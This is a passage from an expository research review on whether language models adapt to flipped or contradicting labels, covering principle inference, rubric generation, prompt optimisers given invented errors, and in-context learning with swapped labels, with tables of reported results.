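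The preferences for cats, green and lemon ice cream are better evidence that a model learned details from the data. On this dataset, inverting the default judge gave 62.2 per cent agreement, compared with 86.7 per cent for the inferred principles. Findeis and colleagues did not flip this dataset. Doing so would have given them a control without a strong prior.

Findeis and colleagues also inferred principles from two groups of real people with different tastes, using PRISM, a collection of preferences from raters around the world. Group A were raters born in one region who tended to like the model Mistral-7b, and group B were raters born in another region who tended to dislike Llama-2-7b. They used 30 of group A's choices and 80 of group B's. Most of the principles GPT-4o inferred for group A were to prefer concise answers, while many of those for group B were to prefer more detailed ones.

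| Source of the principles | Agreement with group A | Agreement with group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 77.2% | 37.9% |
| Group B | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| None (default judge) | 58.3% | 57.1% |

Each group's own principles did better than the default judge, and inverting the judge's choices would not have helped with either group. The figures for a group's own principles are somewhat inflated because those principles were tested on the same pairs used to write them. But overfitting would not explain why group A's principles did worse than chance on group B. They seem to have captured a taste that group B didn't share. The two groups also saw different answers, so this isn't a pure flip.

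### Writing principles and applying them

When GPT-3.5-Turbo applied the principles that GPT-4o had written from the flipped AlpacaEval pairs, it agreed with the flipped labels only 39.5 per cent of the time. That is worse than chance and less than four points better than its own default judgement. Its agreement was 67.4 per cent when it applied the principles that GPT-4o had written from the original labels.

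For the same descriptions, the label-following score is 0.20 with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the scorer and 0.94 with GPT-4o. An experimenter who used only GPT-3.5-Turbo would have concluded that the descriptions had hardly reversed.

GPT-3.5-Turbo had followed unwelcome principles in the test with thirty made-up pairs, so it was able to choose bad answers. The AlpacaEval principles required more judgement, because it is harder to tell which answer "lacks depth in analysis" than which one names the wrong capital. When no principle clearly applies, a model that is supposed to choose at random may well choose the answer it would normally choose. On the larger test set, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 54.2 per cent, slightly better than chance.

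Two Claude models from 2024 scored between the OpenAI models. Findeis and colleagues gave them the list that had performed best on the flipped training pairs. Claude 3 Opus's agreement rose from a default of 24.2 per cent to 58.8 per cent, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 36.9 to 59.7 per cent. GPT-4o reached 70.0 per cent with the same list.

Clifford and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original study, examined the scorer's role more closely in June 2026. They used six models, including GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4-mini, on preferences with their original labels. They applied each list of principles in two ways. In the first, a model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the second, a model voted on each principle separately and a program counted the votes. The two methods gave the same answer for only 73 per cent of the pairs.

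The model that read the whole list judged 64.5 per cent of new pairs correctly, compared with 60.7 per cent for the vote count. Clifford and colleagues argue that the model can fill gaps in the list with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy comes from those preferences rather than the principles. This helps with ordinary labels, because the model and the raters mostly prefer the same things, but it would lower the label-following score when the labels are flipped.

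Counting votes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a model still has to interpret each principle. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they favoured the same answer only about 72 per cent of the time. When a single model repeated the task, it agreed with itself about 81 per cent of the time.

### What the filter contributes

The testing and filtering steps respond to a flip automatically. The model that casts the votes doesn't see the labels, so a flip leaves its votes unchanged but makes every correct vote incorrect and vice versa. This reverses the sign of each principle's net score, which is its number of correct votes minus its number of incorrect ones. For example, if a principle in favour of detailed answers gets 26 correct votes and 14 incorrect ones on the original labels, a flip changes its net score from 12 to −12, and the program discards it.

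So even if a model ignored the labels when it wrote most of its principles, the program would remove the principles that contradicted the labels. But it can't turn "select the more detailed response" into "select the less detailed response", so it can keep a principle against detail only if the model has already proposed one.

Findeis and colleagues measured the filter's contribution by replacing the last two steps with a random draw from the clustered principles.

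| Preferences | Scorer | All five steps | No testing or filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, green and lemon ice cream | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 92.2% | 69.4% |
| False, useless and impolite | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 84.4% | 31.1% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-4o | 66.4% | 40.8% |

Without filtering, agreement with the flipped preferences fell below chance in both tests. For the made-up pairs, unfiltered principles agreed with the original labels 69.4 per cent of the time when inferred from those labels, and 68.9 per cent when inferred from the flipped ones. The score for following labels is about 0.01, compared with 0.91 after filtering.

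That 0.01 is very uncertain, because results varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 31 and 18 points). It also doesn't prove that GPT-3.5-Turbo ignored the labels. One of the two generation prompts always asks for bad traits, so an unfiltered list is likely to mix principles for and against good answers under either labelling.

There is no unfiltered AlpacaEval result with the original labels, so we again use the default judge's agreement with those labels instead. This gives a following score of 0.30 without filtering and 0.86 with it. By this rough measure, filtering accounts for about two thirds of GPT-4o's reversal. The other third suggests that the labels affected what GPT-4o wrote, or at least that enough of its principles went against its usual preferences to influence the scorer.

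When GPT-4o wrote its principles from a single neutral prompt, agreement with the flipped AlpacaEval labels was 65.9 per cent, almost the same as before. The result therefore didn't depend on telling the model that the annotator was looking for bad answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have depended more on this hint, since its agreement on the flipped made-up pairs fell from 84.4 to 62.8 per cent.

In the other variation, the model saw five pairs at once and wrote ten principles. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 72.1 per cent, about the same as the inverted default judge's. So GPT-4o could adapt without seeing the pairs one at a time, although five pairs are far fewer than the thirty demonstrations in the five-task study.

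So the filter may well explain why the two studies disagree. Liu, Yu and He flipped the labels only for their one-prompt method, which doesn't check descriptions against the data. Running iterative refinement or HypoGeniC with flipped labels would show how much selection matters, but nobody seems to have done it.

Selection keeps some principles that fit the training pairs only by luck. In Clifford and colleagues' study, the vote count was right for 69.5 per cent of the training pairs but only 60.7 per cent of the new ones. They reduced the gap by discarding weak principles earlier and having a model rewrite mediocre ones after showing it where they had succeeded and failed, which raised accuracy on new pairs to 64.6 per cent.

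Selection can also reveal preferences that a model would be unlikely to suggest as signs of quality. With the original AlpacaEval labels, three of the six lists favoured verbose or redundant answers. In a separate study of about 13,000 preferences, Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of selecting the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It predicted 57.7 per cent of the PRISM choices to which it applied, and 57.1 per cent of those from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models' answers. The longer answers may have had other merits, so this doesn't prove that raters wanted padding. But a list based only on the model's prior would probably have favoured concise answers.

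### Similar checks in rubric methods

Several methods for writing grading rubrics also check them against preference labels. *OpenRubrics* and *CDRRM* have a model use each new rubric to compare the answers it was based on, and keep the rubric only if the result matches the label. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five rubrics per pair by default and refines or discards those that don't reproduce the original preference.

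This check is weaker than the one in Inverse Constitutional AI, which tests each principle on all the training pairs. A rubric can pass because it describes a peculiarity of the answers it came from. It can also pass without affecting the model's choice. Suppose a model would choose the preferred answer in 75 of 100 pairs without help. If its rubrics are all just "choose the more helpful answer" and don't change its choices, 75 of them will pass, but only 25 would pass with flipped labels. The pass rate on ordinary labels is therefore weak evidence of whether the rubrics depend on the examples.

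*CDRRM* provides some evidence that rubrics can add more than this. On three benchmarks, a model averaged 76.4 per cent accuracy without a rubric, 79.0 per cent with rubrics written in a single step, and 85.8 per cent with rubrics written after first comparing the two answers. According to the paper, the one-step rubrics did worse because they often came from "generic priors". But the benchmarks use conventional preferences, so the better rubrics might still fail for raters with unusual ones.

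*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses labels both to write criteria and to weight them. A model proposes criteria that distinguish chosen from rejected answers, and a program learns each criterion's weight from about 36,600 preferences. This method was right on 82.8 per cent of RubricBench, a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 59.0 per cent for rubrics that the same model wrote from the question alone and 83.1 per cent for rubrics written by people.

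Their formula adds up the votes on the individual criteria:

F = Σ αᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

Here z is positive if the criterion favours the first answer and negative if it favours the second, w is the criterion's overall weight, and α is its relevance to the question. If F is positive, the first answer wins. Neither α nor w can be negative, so if all the preferences were flipped, training could reduce the weight of "is accurate" to zero but couldn't make accuracy count against an answer. To predict the flipped choices, the model would have to propose criteria such as "contains a factual error", as in Inverse Constitutional AI.

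*C2* (2026) trains a model to classify a rubric as helpful or misleading before using it. If the model classifies the rubric as misleading, it compares the answers without the rubric. This protects against bad rubrics, but a model trained on ordinary preferences might also reject a rubric that accurately describes raters who like blunt or careless answers.

None of these methods appears to have been tested with every label flipped. The closest test is in *PaTaRM* (2025), which retrained a rubric-based model after randomly flipping between 10 and 50 per cent of the preference labels. Flipping half the labels at random makes them all random, so this test measures resistance to noise.

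### Labels that contradict a current model's standards

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) show, without flipping any labels, that labels can change what newer models write, in this case Claude models of the 5.5 generation. In their main task, an AI agent inspects a made-up cloud system and reports its security problems. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of twelve systems, and a report had to pass every question.

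Opus's first checklists passed only 5.6 per cent of the correct reports. Many questions were about things the task did not require, such as advice on fixing the problems. Asgari and colleagues then showed Opus 36 reports with pass or fail labels and pointed out where its checklist's verdicts differed from the labels. After one revision, the checklists passed between 80.6 and 83.3 per cent of correct reports and still caught the flawed ones.

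The labels contradicted Opus's idea of a good report, and Opus changed its description to fit them. This conflict is milder than a flip because Opus had to drop unnecessary requirements rather than reward bad reports. Opus also had the disagreements marked for it, much like a model working with HypoGeniC.

The improvement was lost when Opus reviewed the checklists further without labels. Opus had learned from the labelled reports to ask whether a report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. When Asgari and colleagues asked it to look for ambiguities and gaps in the checklists, it deleted this question for nearly every system, and in one note called it vague. Before the review, the checklists caught every report that omitted a problem the checklists' author hadn't anticipated. After four rounds, they caught 25 per cent in one run and 8 per cent in another.

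The same thing happened with human labels. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers that annotators had checked against source texts, labelled examples raised the pass rate for faithful answers from 42.9 to 71.4 per cent. One round of review without labels lowered it to 46.4 per cent.

Having the model write its own test cases didn't reveal the problem either. It wrote 72 reports along with the verdicts they should receive, and the scorer agreed with at least 71 of those verdicts in every round, even though the checklists were still failing 94 per cent of the real correct reports. The test cases missed this because the model had written its "good" reports to the same mistaken standard.

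## Invented errors: feedback from models that rewrite prompts

A model that repairs prompts also has to describe a class from examples, which are the inputs on which a prompt fails. In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (February 2024), Ma and colleagues tested whether such a model's feedback on the prompt depends on those failures. They had GPT-4 diagnose errors that another model had never made and rewrite the prompt based on that diagnosis. The resulting prompts worked about as well as those based on real errors on three of four tasks, and slightly worse on the fourth.

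### Flipping the answers instead of the labels

For each failure, GPT-4 saw a question, the correct answer and the answer given by the other model, the *target*. Ma and colleagues flipped the target's answers and left the correct ones alone, so their test is a relative of the label flip. On a yes-or-no question, flipping turns a right answer into an apparent error and a wrong one into an apparent success. It exchanges failures and successes much as a label flip exchanges two classes. (The paper doesn't specify whether they removed the answers that flipping had made correct, or how they changed answers that were numbers.)

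But GPT-4 saw only failures, so it had no contrast between two groups to reverse. Feedback grounded in the errors should have changed but not reversed, so the following score doesn't apply here.

The target was Llama-2-70B-chat, an open-weight model from 2023. The tasks came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They were counting the objects in a sentence, working out whether a walk ends where it began, detecting sarcasm, and choosing the question that fits an answer. Each search started from ten prompts and ran for ten rounds. In every round, GPT-4 received four errors per prompt and wrote two new versions, and a program kept the five best prompts.

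They tried two ways of getting feedback. With APO, an existing method, they asked for three reasons why the prompt failed and then requested new prompts separately. With their own variant, APO-Sum, they asked GPT-4 to analyse each error, group the causes and slightly revise the prompt, all in one response.

With both methods, accuracy changed similarly for real and invented errors on navigation, sarcasm and question selection. On object counting, invented errors led to slightly lower accuracy, though the best scores were close.

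This doesn't yet show that GPT-4 ignored the errors. The program judged new prompts by the same real scores in both conditions, so it could discard poor prompts that came from bad feedback, much as filtering against the labels removed bad inferred principles. Seeing real errors may also have helped GPT-4 little in the first place. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 paraphrased the prompts without seeing any errors, and on many tasks this worked about as well as the methods that used feedback.

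### Comparing the feedback itself

The errors can affect accuracy only if they influence the feedback, the feedback influences the new prompt, and the new prompt influences the target's answers. If the accuracies match, any of these steps could have failed. GPT-4 might have written quite different feedback about the invented errors, but Llama might have disregarded the new instructions in both conditions. That is a real possibility, because when Ma and colleagues inserted simple test instructions, such as to include the word "Alright", Llama followed them less than half the time in most rounds. Comparing the feedback directly tests whether the errors influence it.

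They made this comparison for object counting only. They pooled the feedback from Llama's invented errors, Llama's real errors, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's real errors so that all three sources would share the same categories. GPT-4 then read the pooled feedback in batches and assigned each item to an existing cluster or created a new one.

The sources largely shared the same complaints, most of which someone could write without seeing a wrong answer. Complaints that appeared in only one source generally made up less than 2 per cent of its feedback. One common complaint, that the target might not count "a" or "an" as one, accounted for 12 per cent of the feedback on invented errors, 20 per cent on Llama's real errors and 22.7 per cent on GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Other complaints were that the prompt was unclear about plurals, numbers written as words, or compound items such as "a head of broccoli".

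From the second round on, more than half of GPT-4's feedback also repeated an issue raised in an earlier round for the same prompt. One prompt told the target to pay particular attention to "a" and "an" because they imply one item. GPT-4 then complained that the prompt didn't clearly specify this. That complaint is wrong regardless of what errors the target made.

The clusters are weaker evidence, because they group feedback by topic and can hide differences within a topic. In one printed example from the "a" and "an" cluster, GPT-4 suggests that the target counts "a" as two, which would make totals too high. In another, it suggests that the target overlooks the item, which would make them too low. In the first example, GPT-4 also notes that every answer shown was one more than the correct total, so it had evidently compared the numbers in that case.

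The clustering prompt may also have made the feedback look more uniform, because it used the complaint about "a" and "an" as a worked example. The difference between 12 and 20 per cent isn't trivial. On this complaint, the feedback on Llama's real errors was closer to that on another model's real errors than to that on Llama's invented ones.

### Generic advice or blindness to the errors

Perhaps the prompts only needed generic advice. "Count three violins as three items" is sensible advice for a counting prompt, whatever errors the target model made. GPT-4 could therefore have taken the errors into account and still produced generic advice.

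Another result from Ma and colleagues fits this explanation. They took prompts from the first two rounds of feedback and had GPT-4 paraphrase them repeatedly. On most tasks, the best of these paraphrases beat the best paraphrases of the original prompts, so the feedback had added something useful, though GPT-4 could have supplied it from general knowledge.

An experimenter can test whether generic advice is enough by asking a model for a better prompt without showing it any errors. If the new prompt works as well as one based on real errors, the errors weren't needed for that task, though the model might still have been able to use them. Testing whether it can use them requires errors that contain something it can't guess, such as a company's internal names for its departments. A model that doesn't use the errors will fail on such a task, however good its general advice is.

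A third option is to invent errors that all have one specific cause, for example by making every total too high by the number of plural nouns, and check whether the feedback identifies that cause.

Research on code has adopted similar controls. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), which studies models that repair their own programs, points out that an apparent benefit of feedback may come from a longer prompt, its formatting or another attempt. To control for such effects, *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compares real feedback with a placebo that keeps the same template and counts but randomly reassigns the inputs and faults.

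### Whether newer optimisers need true errors

The closest later test corrupted the answer key instead of the target's answers. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to do the tasks and rewrite the prompts. The tasks were graduate-level science questions, arithmetic with made-up operators, and puzzles about who is lying. They compared correct and incorrect answer keys twelve times and found no significant drop in accuracy with the incorrect ones.

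However, the comparisons were likely to detect only a large drop. Those with thirty runs had a 79 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, and those with five had a 12 per cent chance.

Leaving out the correct answers significantly lowered accuracy on the puzzles, at least when each new prompt replaced the old one without a check. Claude also did better on the puzzles and the arithmetic when it saw examples than when it was only told to improve the prompt, although it made no detectable difference whether the examples' answers were right. Melcer and colleagues think that Claude mostly learned general habits, such as reasoning step by step and not giving up with "unknown". A wrong answer key can also teach Claude not to give up, whenever the key gives a definite answer.

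For the science questions, the false answer was always the option after the correct one, so a prompt could in principle have produced the false answers by telling Claude to work out the correct answer and then choose the next option. But Claude didn't learn to reproduce them, even after a hundred rounds on the same thirty questions. Anyone who knew the science would be more likely to suspect that the answer key was wrong than to infer this rule.

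One of their best prompts for the puzzles came from a false diagnosis. Claude, which was also the critic in this run, wrote that all three people in a puzzle were telling the truth, although the clues didn't determine whether one of them was. From this it generalised that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the new prompt nearly banned the answer "unknown". Accuracy improved because "unknown" was usually wrong. Feedback based on the real answers typically led to milder instructions, which Claude often failed to follow. So false feedback can improve accuracy as much as true feedback even when the optimiser acts on it, which is another reason not to judge the optimiser's use of the errors by accuracy alone.

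Feedback can also do harm when there is no error to explain. In an example from *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), revising a prompt in response to a failure raised its accuracy from 74.1 to 88.9 per cent, while revising the same original prompt in response to a correct answer lowered it to 38.5 per cent. Failures also led to better prompts after one round on object counting and navigation, two of the tasks in the 2024 experiment. The harm was visible because these were single revisions with no selection afterwards. A search that keeps only the best prompts would have discarded the bad revision.

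#### Leaving the errors out

Most other recent studies withhold information instead of falsifying it. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) found that its optimiser did nearly as well without labelled data as with it on six of nine tasks. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B improve prompts for five tests, with and without seeing its own failures. In one version without examples, they also tried each new prompt on three questions before considering it further.

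| Test | Original prompt | No examples | No examples, with a trial | Failures shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 34.0% | 40.8% | 46.3% | 67.7% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 62.7% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 70.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 65.3% | 61.8% | 63.3% | 62.2% |
| HotpotQA (questions on several texts) | 37.6% | 36.7% | 37.6% | 36.9% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 30.0% | 29.5% | 36.5% | 32.3% |

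Showing the failures raised accuracy by an average of 8.0 points, compared with 4.5 for the version with a trial but no examples and 1.4 for the version with neither. But most of that advantage came from LiveBench-Math. On the other four tests, the average gain was 1.5 points with failures and 2.5 with a trial but no examples. Each result comes from a single search, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

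#### Tasks that general knowledge can't solve

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, included tasks whose rules appear only in the failures. In one, a prompt has to sort customer requests into six queues, but the original prompt doesn't name them. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the prompt under three conditions:

- Without any feedback, accuracy was 0 per cent.
- With four failures and their correct answers, but starting again from the original prompt each time, it reached 50 per cent.
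- When each revision built on the best prompt so far, which brought new failures into view, it reached 92.5 per cent.

Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0, 50 and 95 per cent. By contrast, GPT-4.1-mini reached 100 per cent on a task about date formats without seeing any failures. An experimenter who tested only that task would have found that the errors made no difference.

Newer optimisers can therefore use errors when the task requires it. But they sometimes fail even to copy a queue's name from a correct answer, which is easier than diagnosing a mistake. On a task with twelve categories of banking query, GPT-4.1-mini's final prompts named only 5.6 of them on average, and accuracy was 37.2 per cent. When Yang and Shi added a sentence telling the model to copy every task-specific fact from the feedback into the prompt, the average rose to 11.7 and accuracy to 85.6 per cent. *GEPA* (2025), an optimiser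 that reads the target's working and the evaluator's comments, already included a similar instruction and reached 66.4 per cent accuracy.

Errors can even have too much influence. In another task, GPT-4.1-mini had to improve a program that reads file sizes such as "10KB" and "4MiB". Without feedback, its revisions handled 43.1 per cent of the difficult formats that were missing from the first four failures, but only 31.8 per cent when it was shown those failures. The model had focused on the errors it was shown and relied less on its existing knowledge, the reverse of what GPT-4 seemed to do in 2024.

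Nobody appears to have tried invented errors on tasks like these, or to have compared a newer model's feedback on real and invented errors. The customer requests would suit such a test well. If the failures consistently gave the wrong queue for refund requests, an optimiser that relied on them would write that queue into the prompt, but it couldn't name any queue from its prior alone.

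## Swapped labels when the model classifies instead of describing

In an older and larger group of experiments with flipped labels, the model reads the demonstrations and a new item, such as a film review, and labels the item instead of describing a class. Models have followed flipped labels much more closely in this task than GPT-4o did when it described jokes and hotel reviews. One OpenAI model from 2022 had a following score of 0.84, compared with 0.11 and 0.03 for GPT-4o's descriptions.

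These experiments grew out of a dispute over random labels. According to Kossen and colleagues, Sewon Min and others argued in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that models hardly use the pairing of texts and labels, because accuracy fell only slightly when the labels in the demonstrations were random. On this view, demonstrations show the model which labels exist, what the texts look like and how to format an answer, and the model relies on its prior to choose a label.

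Kossen and colleagues repeated the test with more demonstrations and more large models, and random labels made the models considerably less accurate. With 66 labelled film reviews in the prompt, random labels lowered accuracy by about 25 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMa, an open-weight model from 2023, and by 47 points for the 65-billion-parameter version. Min and others had used only 16 demonstrations, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters. On some of their tasks, the models may also have been close to guessing even with correct labels, in which case random labels could not have lowered accuracy much.

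Flipping the labels tests whether a model can adopt a pairing of inputs and labels that contradicts its prior. A drop in accuracy under random labels doesn't show this, only that the model uses the pairing.

### Large and small models

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped labels in six two-way classification tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class. They raised the share of flipped labels in the demonstrations from 0% to 100% but kept the original labels for the test items.

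The models tested date from 2020 to 2022. Flipping the labels in the demonstrations hardly changed the small models' accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3 per cent to 22.5, which gives a label-following score of 0.84. Google's PaLM dropped as low as 31 per cent. The GPT-3 models fell no lower than about 50 per cent, so the flipped demonstrations disrupted their answers without reversing them.

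Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior appears as models get larger. PaLM is the best evidence, because its three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had the same training data and differed only in size. The results from the OpenAI models are harder to interpret. The largest GPT-3 model apparently has 175 billion parameters, yet Lu and colleagues count it as "small" because it behaved like the small ones. Nobody outside OpenAI knew the size of text-davinci-002, so something other than size may explain why it followed the flipped labels and GPT-3 did not.

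Small models can also learn something from flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Some were transformers, the usual design, which can access every earlier word in the prompt. Others were state-space models, which carry forward a compressed summary of the text, or hybrids of the two. All seven predicted the flipped labels better with up to 32 demonstrations than with none.

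That is a lenient test, though. Without demonstrations, a model that recognises sentiment gets most of the flipped labels wrong, so its score improves even if the demonstrations only make its answers random. Two of the models, Mamba2 and Zamba2, gained almost nothing from correctly labelled demonstrations but clearly gained from flipped ones, where they had much more room to improve. The gains show that the demonstrations weakened the models' preference for the original labels, but not that any of the models reversed its answers.

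### Reversed answers with less confidence

Kossen and colleagues argue that even large models do not fully override their priors. They looked at the probabilities that models assigned to each label, as well as which label was most probable. A model that gave the flipped label a probability of 51 per cent on every item would have a perfect following score, even though it barely favoured that label.

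They measured this indecision as *entropy*, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across the labels. The table shows how much the entropy rose when Llama 2 models were given 140 film reviews with random or flipped labels instead of correct ones.

| Model | Rise with random labels | Rise with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
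| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.56 | 0.17 |

The two smaller models' predictions were about as uncertain after 140 consistently flipped labels as after 140 random ones. The largest model clearly picked up the consistent pattern, though its predictions were still less certain than with correct labels. It did much worse on news articles with four topics, where the researchers rotated the labels. Its entropy rose almost as much with rotated labels (1.00) as with random ones (1.05).

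Both groups therefore agree that size helps, but they differ mainly on what counts as overriding a prior. Lu and colleagues counted how many answers reversed, and many of the large models' answers did. Kossen and colleagues also expected confidence to keep rising as they added flipped demonstrations, but it levelled off. They concluded that more demonstrations would be unlikely to remove the effect of preferences from training. They couldn't test much longer prompts because their models accepted at most 4,096 tokens (word fragments).

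The loss of confidence may matter more for descriptions than for labels. A slight preference for the flipped pattern is enough to decide a label, which takes one step, but a description takes dozens of words, and the model could return to the familiar pattern partway through. This is speculation, though repeated sampling from the same flipped prompt could test it.

### The number of demonstrations

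*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning: Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels* (November 2025) uses a semantic override rate that would be zero for any model, so the rate can't support the claim in the title. The paper's accuracies show something different. The table gives label-following scores calculated from those accuracies for eight open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on film reviews.

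| Model | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

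With one demonstration, the flip had almost no effect. With eight, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the flipped label for nearly two thirds of the reviews, and every model's score was still rising, so the experiment used too few demonstrations to show that small models can't flip their labels. Larger models in this size range also didn't always follow the flip more, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma followed it less than the 1-billion-parameter one.

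In one task from the same study, a model benefited from demonstrations whose labels were all wrong. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether two questions were paraphrases. It was right 40.6 per cent of the time without demonstrations, 78.4 per cent with eight correctly labelled ones and 71.6 per cent with eight flipped ones. The flipped demonstrations apparently helped it recognise the task, and it then mostly gave the original answers rather than the flipped ones. An experimenter who saw only the rise from 40.6 to 71.6 per cent could mistake this for learning from the labels.

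#### Predicting the turning point

How many flipped demonstrations would be enough? Bigelow and colleagues offer a formula for this, based on the odds form of Bayes' rule with evidence that counts for less as it accumulates:

log odds of the flipped pattern = b + γN^(1 − α)

N is the number of demonstrations. The number b is the model's starting preference, which is negative if it favours the original labels, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is the discount for accumulated evidence. The model is undecided when the log odds are zero, which happens at

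N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the flipped pattern (b = −6.9), with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.3. These values are made up to show the shape of the curve.

| Flipped demonstrations | Probability of the flipped pattern |
|---|---|
| 15 | 3% |
| 30 | 18% |
| 43 | 50% |
| 60 | 87% |
| 100 | over 99% |

An experimenter who stopped at 15 demonstrations would see almost no effect and might conclude that the prior was too strong to override, but 60 demonstrations would reverse most of the answers. Doubling the starting log odds, to a prior of 1,000,000 to 1, moves the turning point from 43 demonstrations to about 115, because each additional demonstration adds less than the last.

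In their flipped sentiment task, which uses financial news and three labels, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. They also changed the prior directly by *activation steering*, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations. The formula predicts how much steering towards the flipped labels should reduce the number of demonstrations needed, and the results supported this prediction too. However, they first fitted the formula to the same model's answers on the same task, so it can estimate results between measurements but can't predict the turning point for an untested model.

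Another test used a different kind of demonstration, in which someone with an unusual personality answers yes-or-no questions. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, adopted the personality after only a few demonstrations, while the smaller models often needed more. If the same holds for flipped labels, more demonstrations can partly make up for a smaller model, and vice versa.

The formula also suggests another reading of the levelling off that Kossen and colleagues found, one their data can't rule out. Evidence that accumulates more and more slowly can look like a plateau over a limited range, even if it would eventually overcome the prior.

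### What the label words mean

Flipped labels are difficult for a model largely because of the words used as labels. Lu and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar" as the labels for reviews. Models almost always learned these labels better than flipped ones. Large models were only slightly less accurate than with the ordinary labels, while small models lost a lot of accuracy, presumably because they had relied on what "positive" and "negative" mean.

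Kossen and colleagues found the same order: models learned ordinary labels fastest, arbitrary ones more slowly and flipped ones slowest of all.

They also built a task in which the model could have no prior about the labels. They took 109 private messages that two of them had exchanged, such as "Sounds good. When are you back again?", and asked models which of the two had written each one. The messages had never been public, so no model could have learned from its training data how either person writes. All but one of the models did better than chance, and accuracy improved with more demonstrations.

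If someone swaps the two names on every message, the task stays equally difficult, because the model has no prior expectation that Author 1 is the one who asks about meetings. A model that learned the first version should learn the second equally well and give the opposite answers. Results from Kossen and colleagues support this. When they labelled film reviews A and B, models learned either assignment of the labels about equally well.

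#### When there are more than two labels

A swap is harder to interpret when it leaves some labels unchanged. *The CRISTAL Method* (Kaufmann, Neubürger and colleagues, 2026) sorts 200 made-up companies into "high growth", "stable" and "time-bomb". These labels have obvious meanings, and a model will associate "time-bomb" with bad finances. Swapping "high growth" and "time-bomb" therefore makes those labels contradict the model's prior, but about half of the companies are "stable" and keep their label.

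The paper's own statistical program classified 88 per cent of the companies correctly when it was given the relationship between each financial indicator and each category. If its answers for "high growth" and "time-bomb" were swapped, it would still be right about most of the stable companies, so it would agree with the original labels about 43 per cent of the time. The language models in the paper, which included GPT-4o, scored close to that without any swap. They stayed near 40 per cent, below the 49 per cent that a program would score by always answering "stable", and more labelled examples didn't help most of them.

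So a score near chance after such a swap could mean a complete reversal, if the experimenter counts agreement with the original labels. It could also mean that the model never learned the categories. Llama 3 70B, for instance, was right 35 per cent of the time with the original labels, even though its prompt included the true probabilities. To measure a reversal, an experimenter would first have to check that the model could classify the companies whose labels would change, and then look only at those companies after the swap.

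### Training

Most people use models that have had *instruction tuning*, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Lu and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. Flan-PaLM was better at learning "foo" and "bar", and the smallest version improved the most (9.6 points). But it was worse at following flipped labels, and its accuracy never fell below guessing even when every label was flipped. Instruction tuning seems to have improved the model's ability to learn new pairings, but strengthened its preference for the words' usual meanings even more.

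The two versions of Llama 3.1 8B in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* show a similar difference. With eight demonstrations, the base version followed the flipped labels more than the instruction-tuned version in four of the five two-label tasks, all except one of the two paraphrase tasks. The gap was largest for hate speech, where the base version had a following score of 0.81 and the instruction-tuned version 0.39. But instruction tuning doesn't always prevent a reversal, since text-davinci-002, which belongs to a family of instruction-tuned models, had one of the clearest reversals.

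This matters for the description experiments because they need a model that can write a description when asked. GPT-4o and the other chat models in those experiments all had this kind of training, so they may have been more likely than a base model to rely on the usual meaning of "truthful" or "funny".

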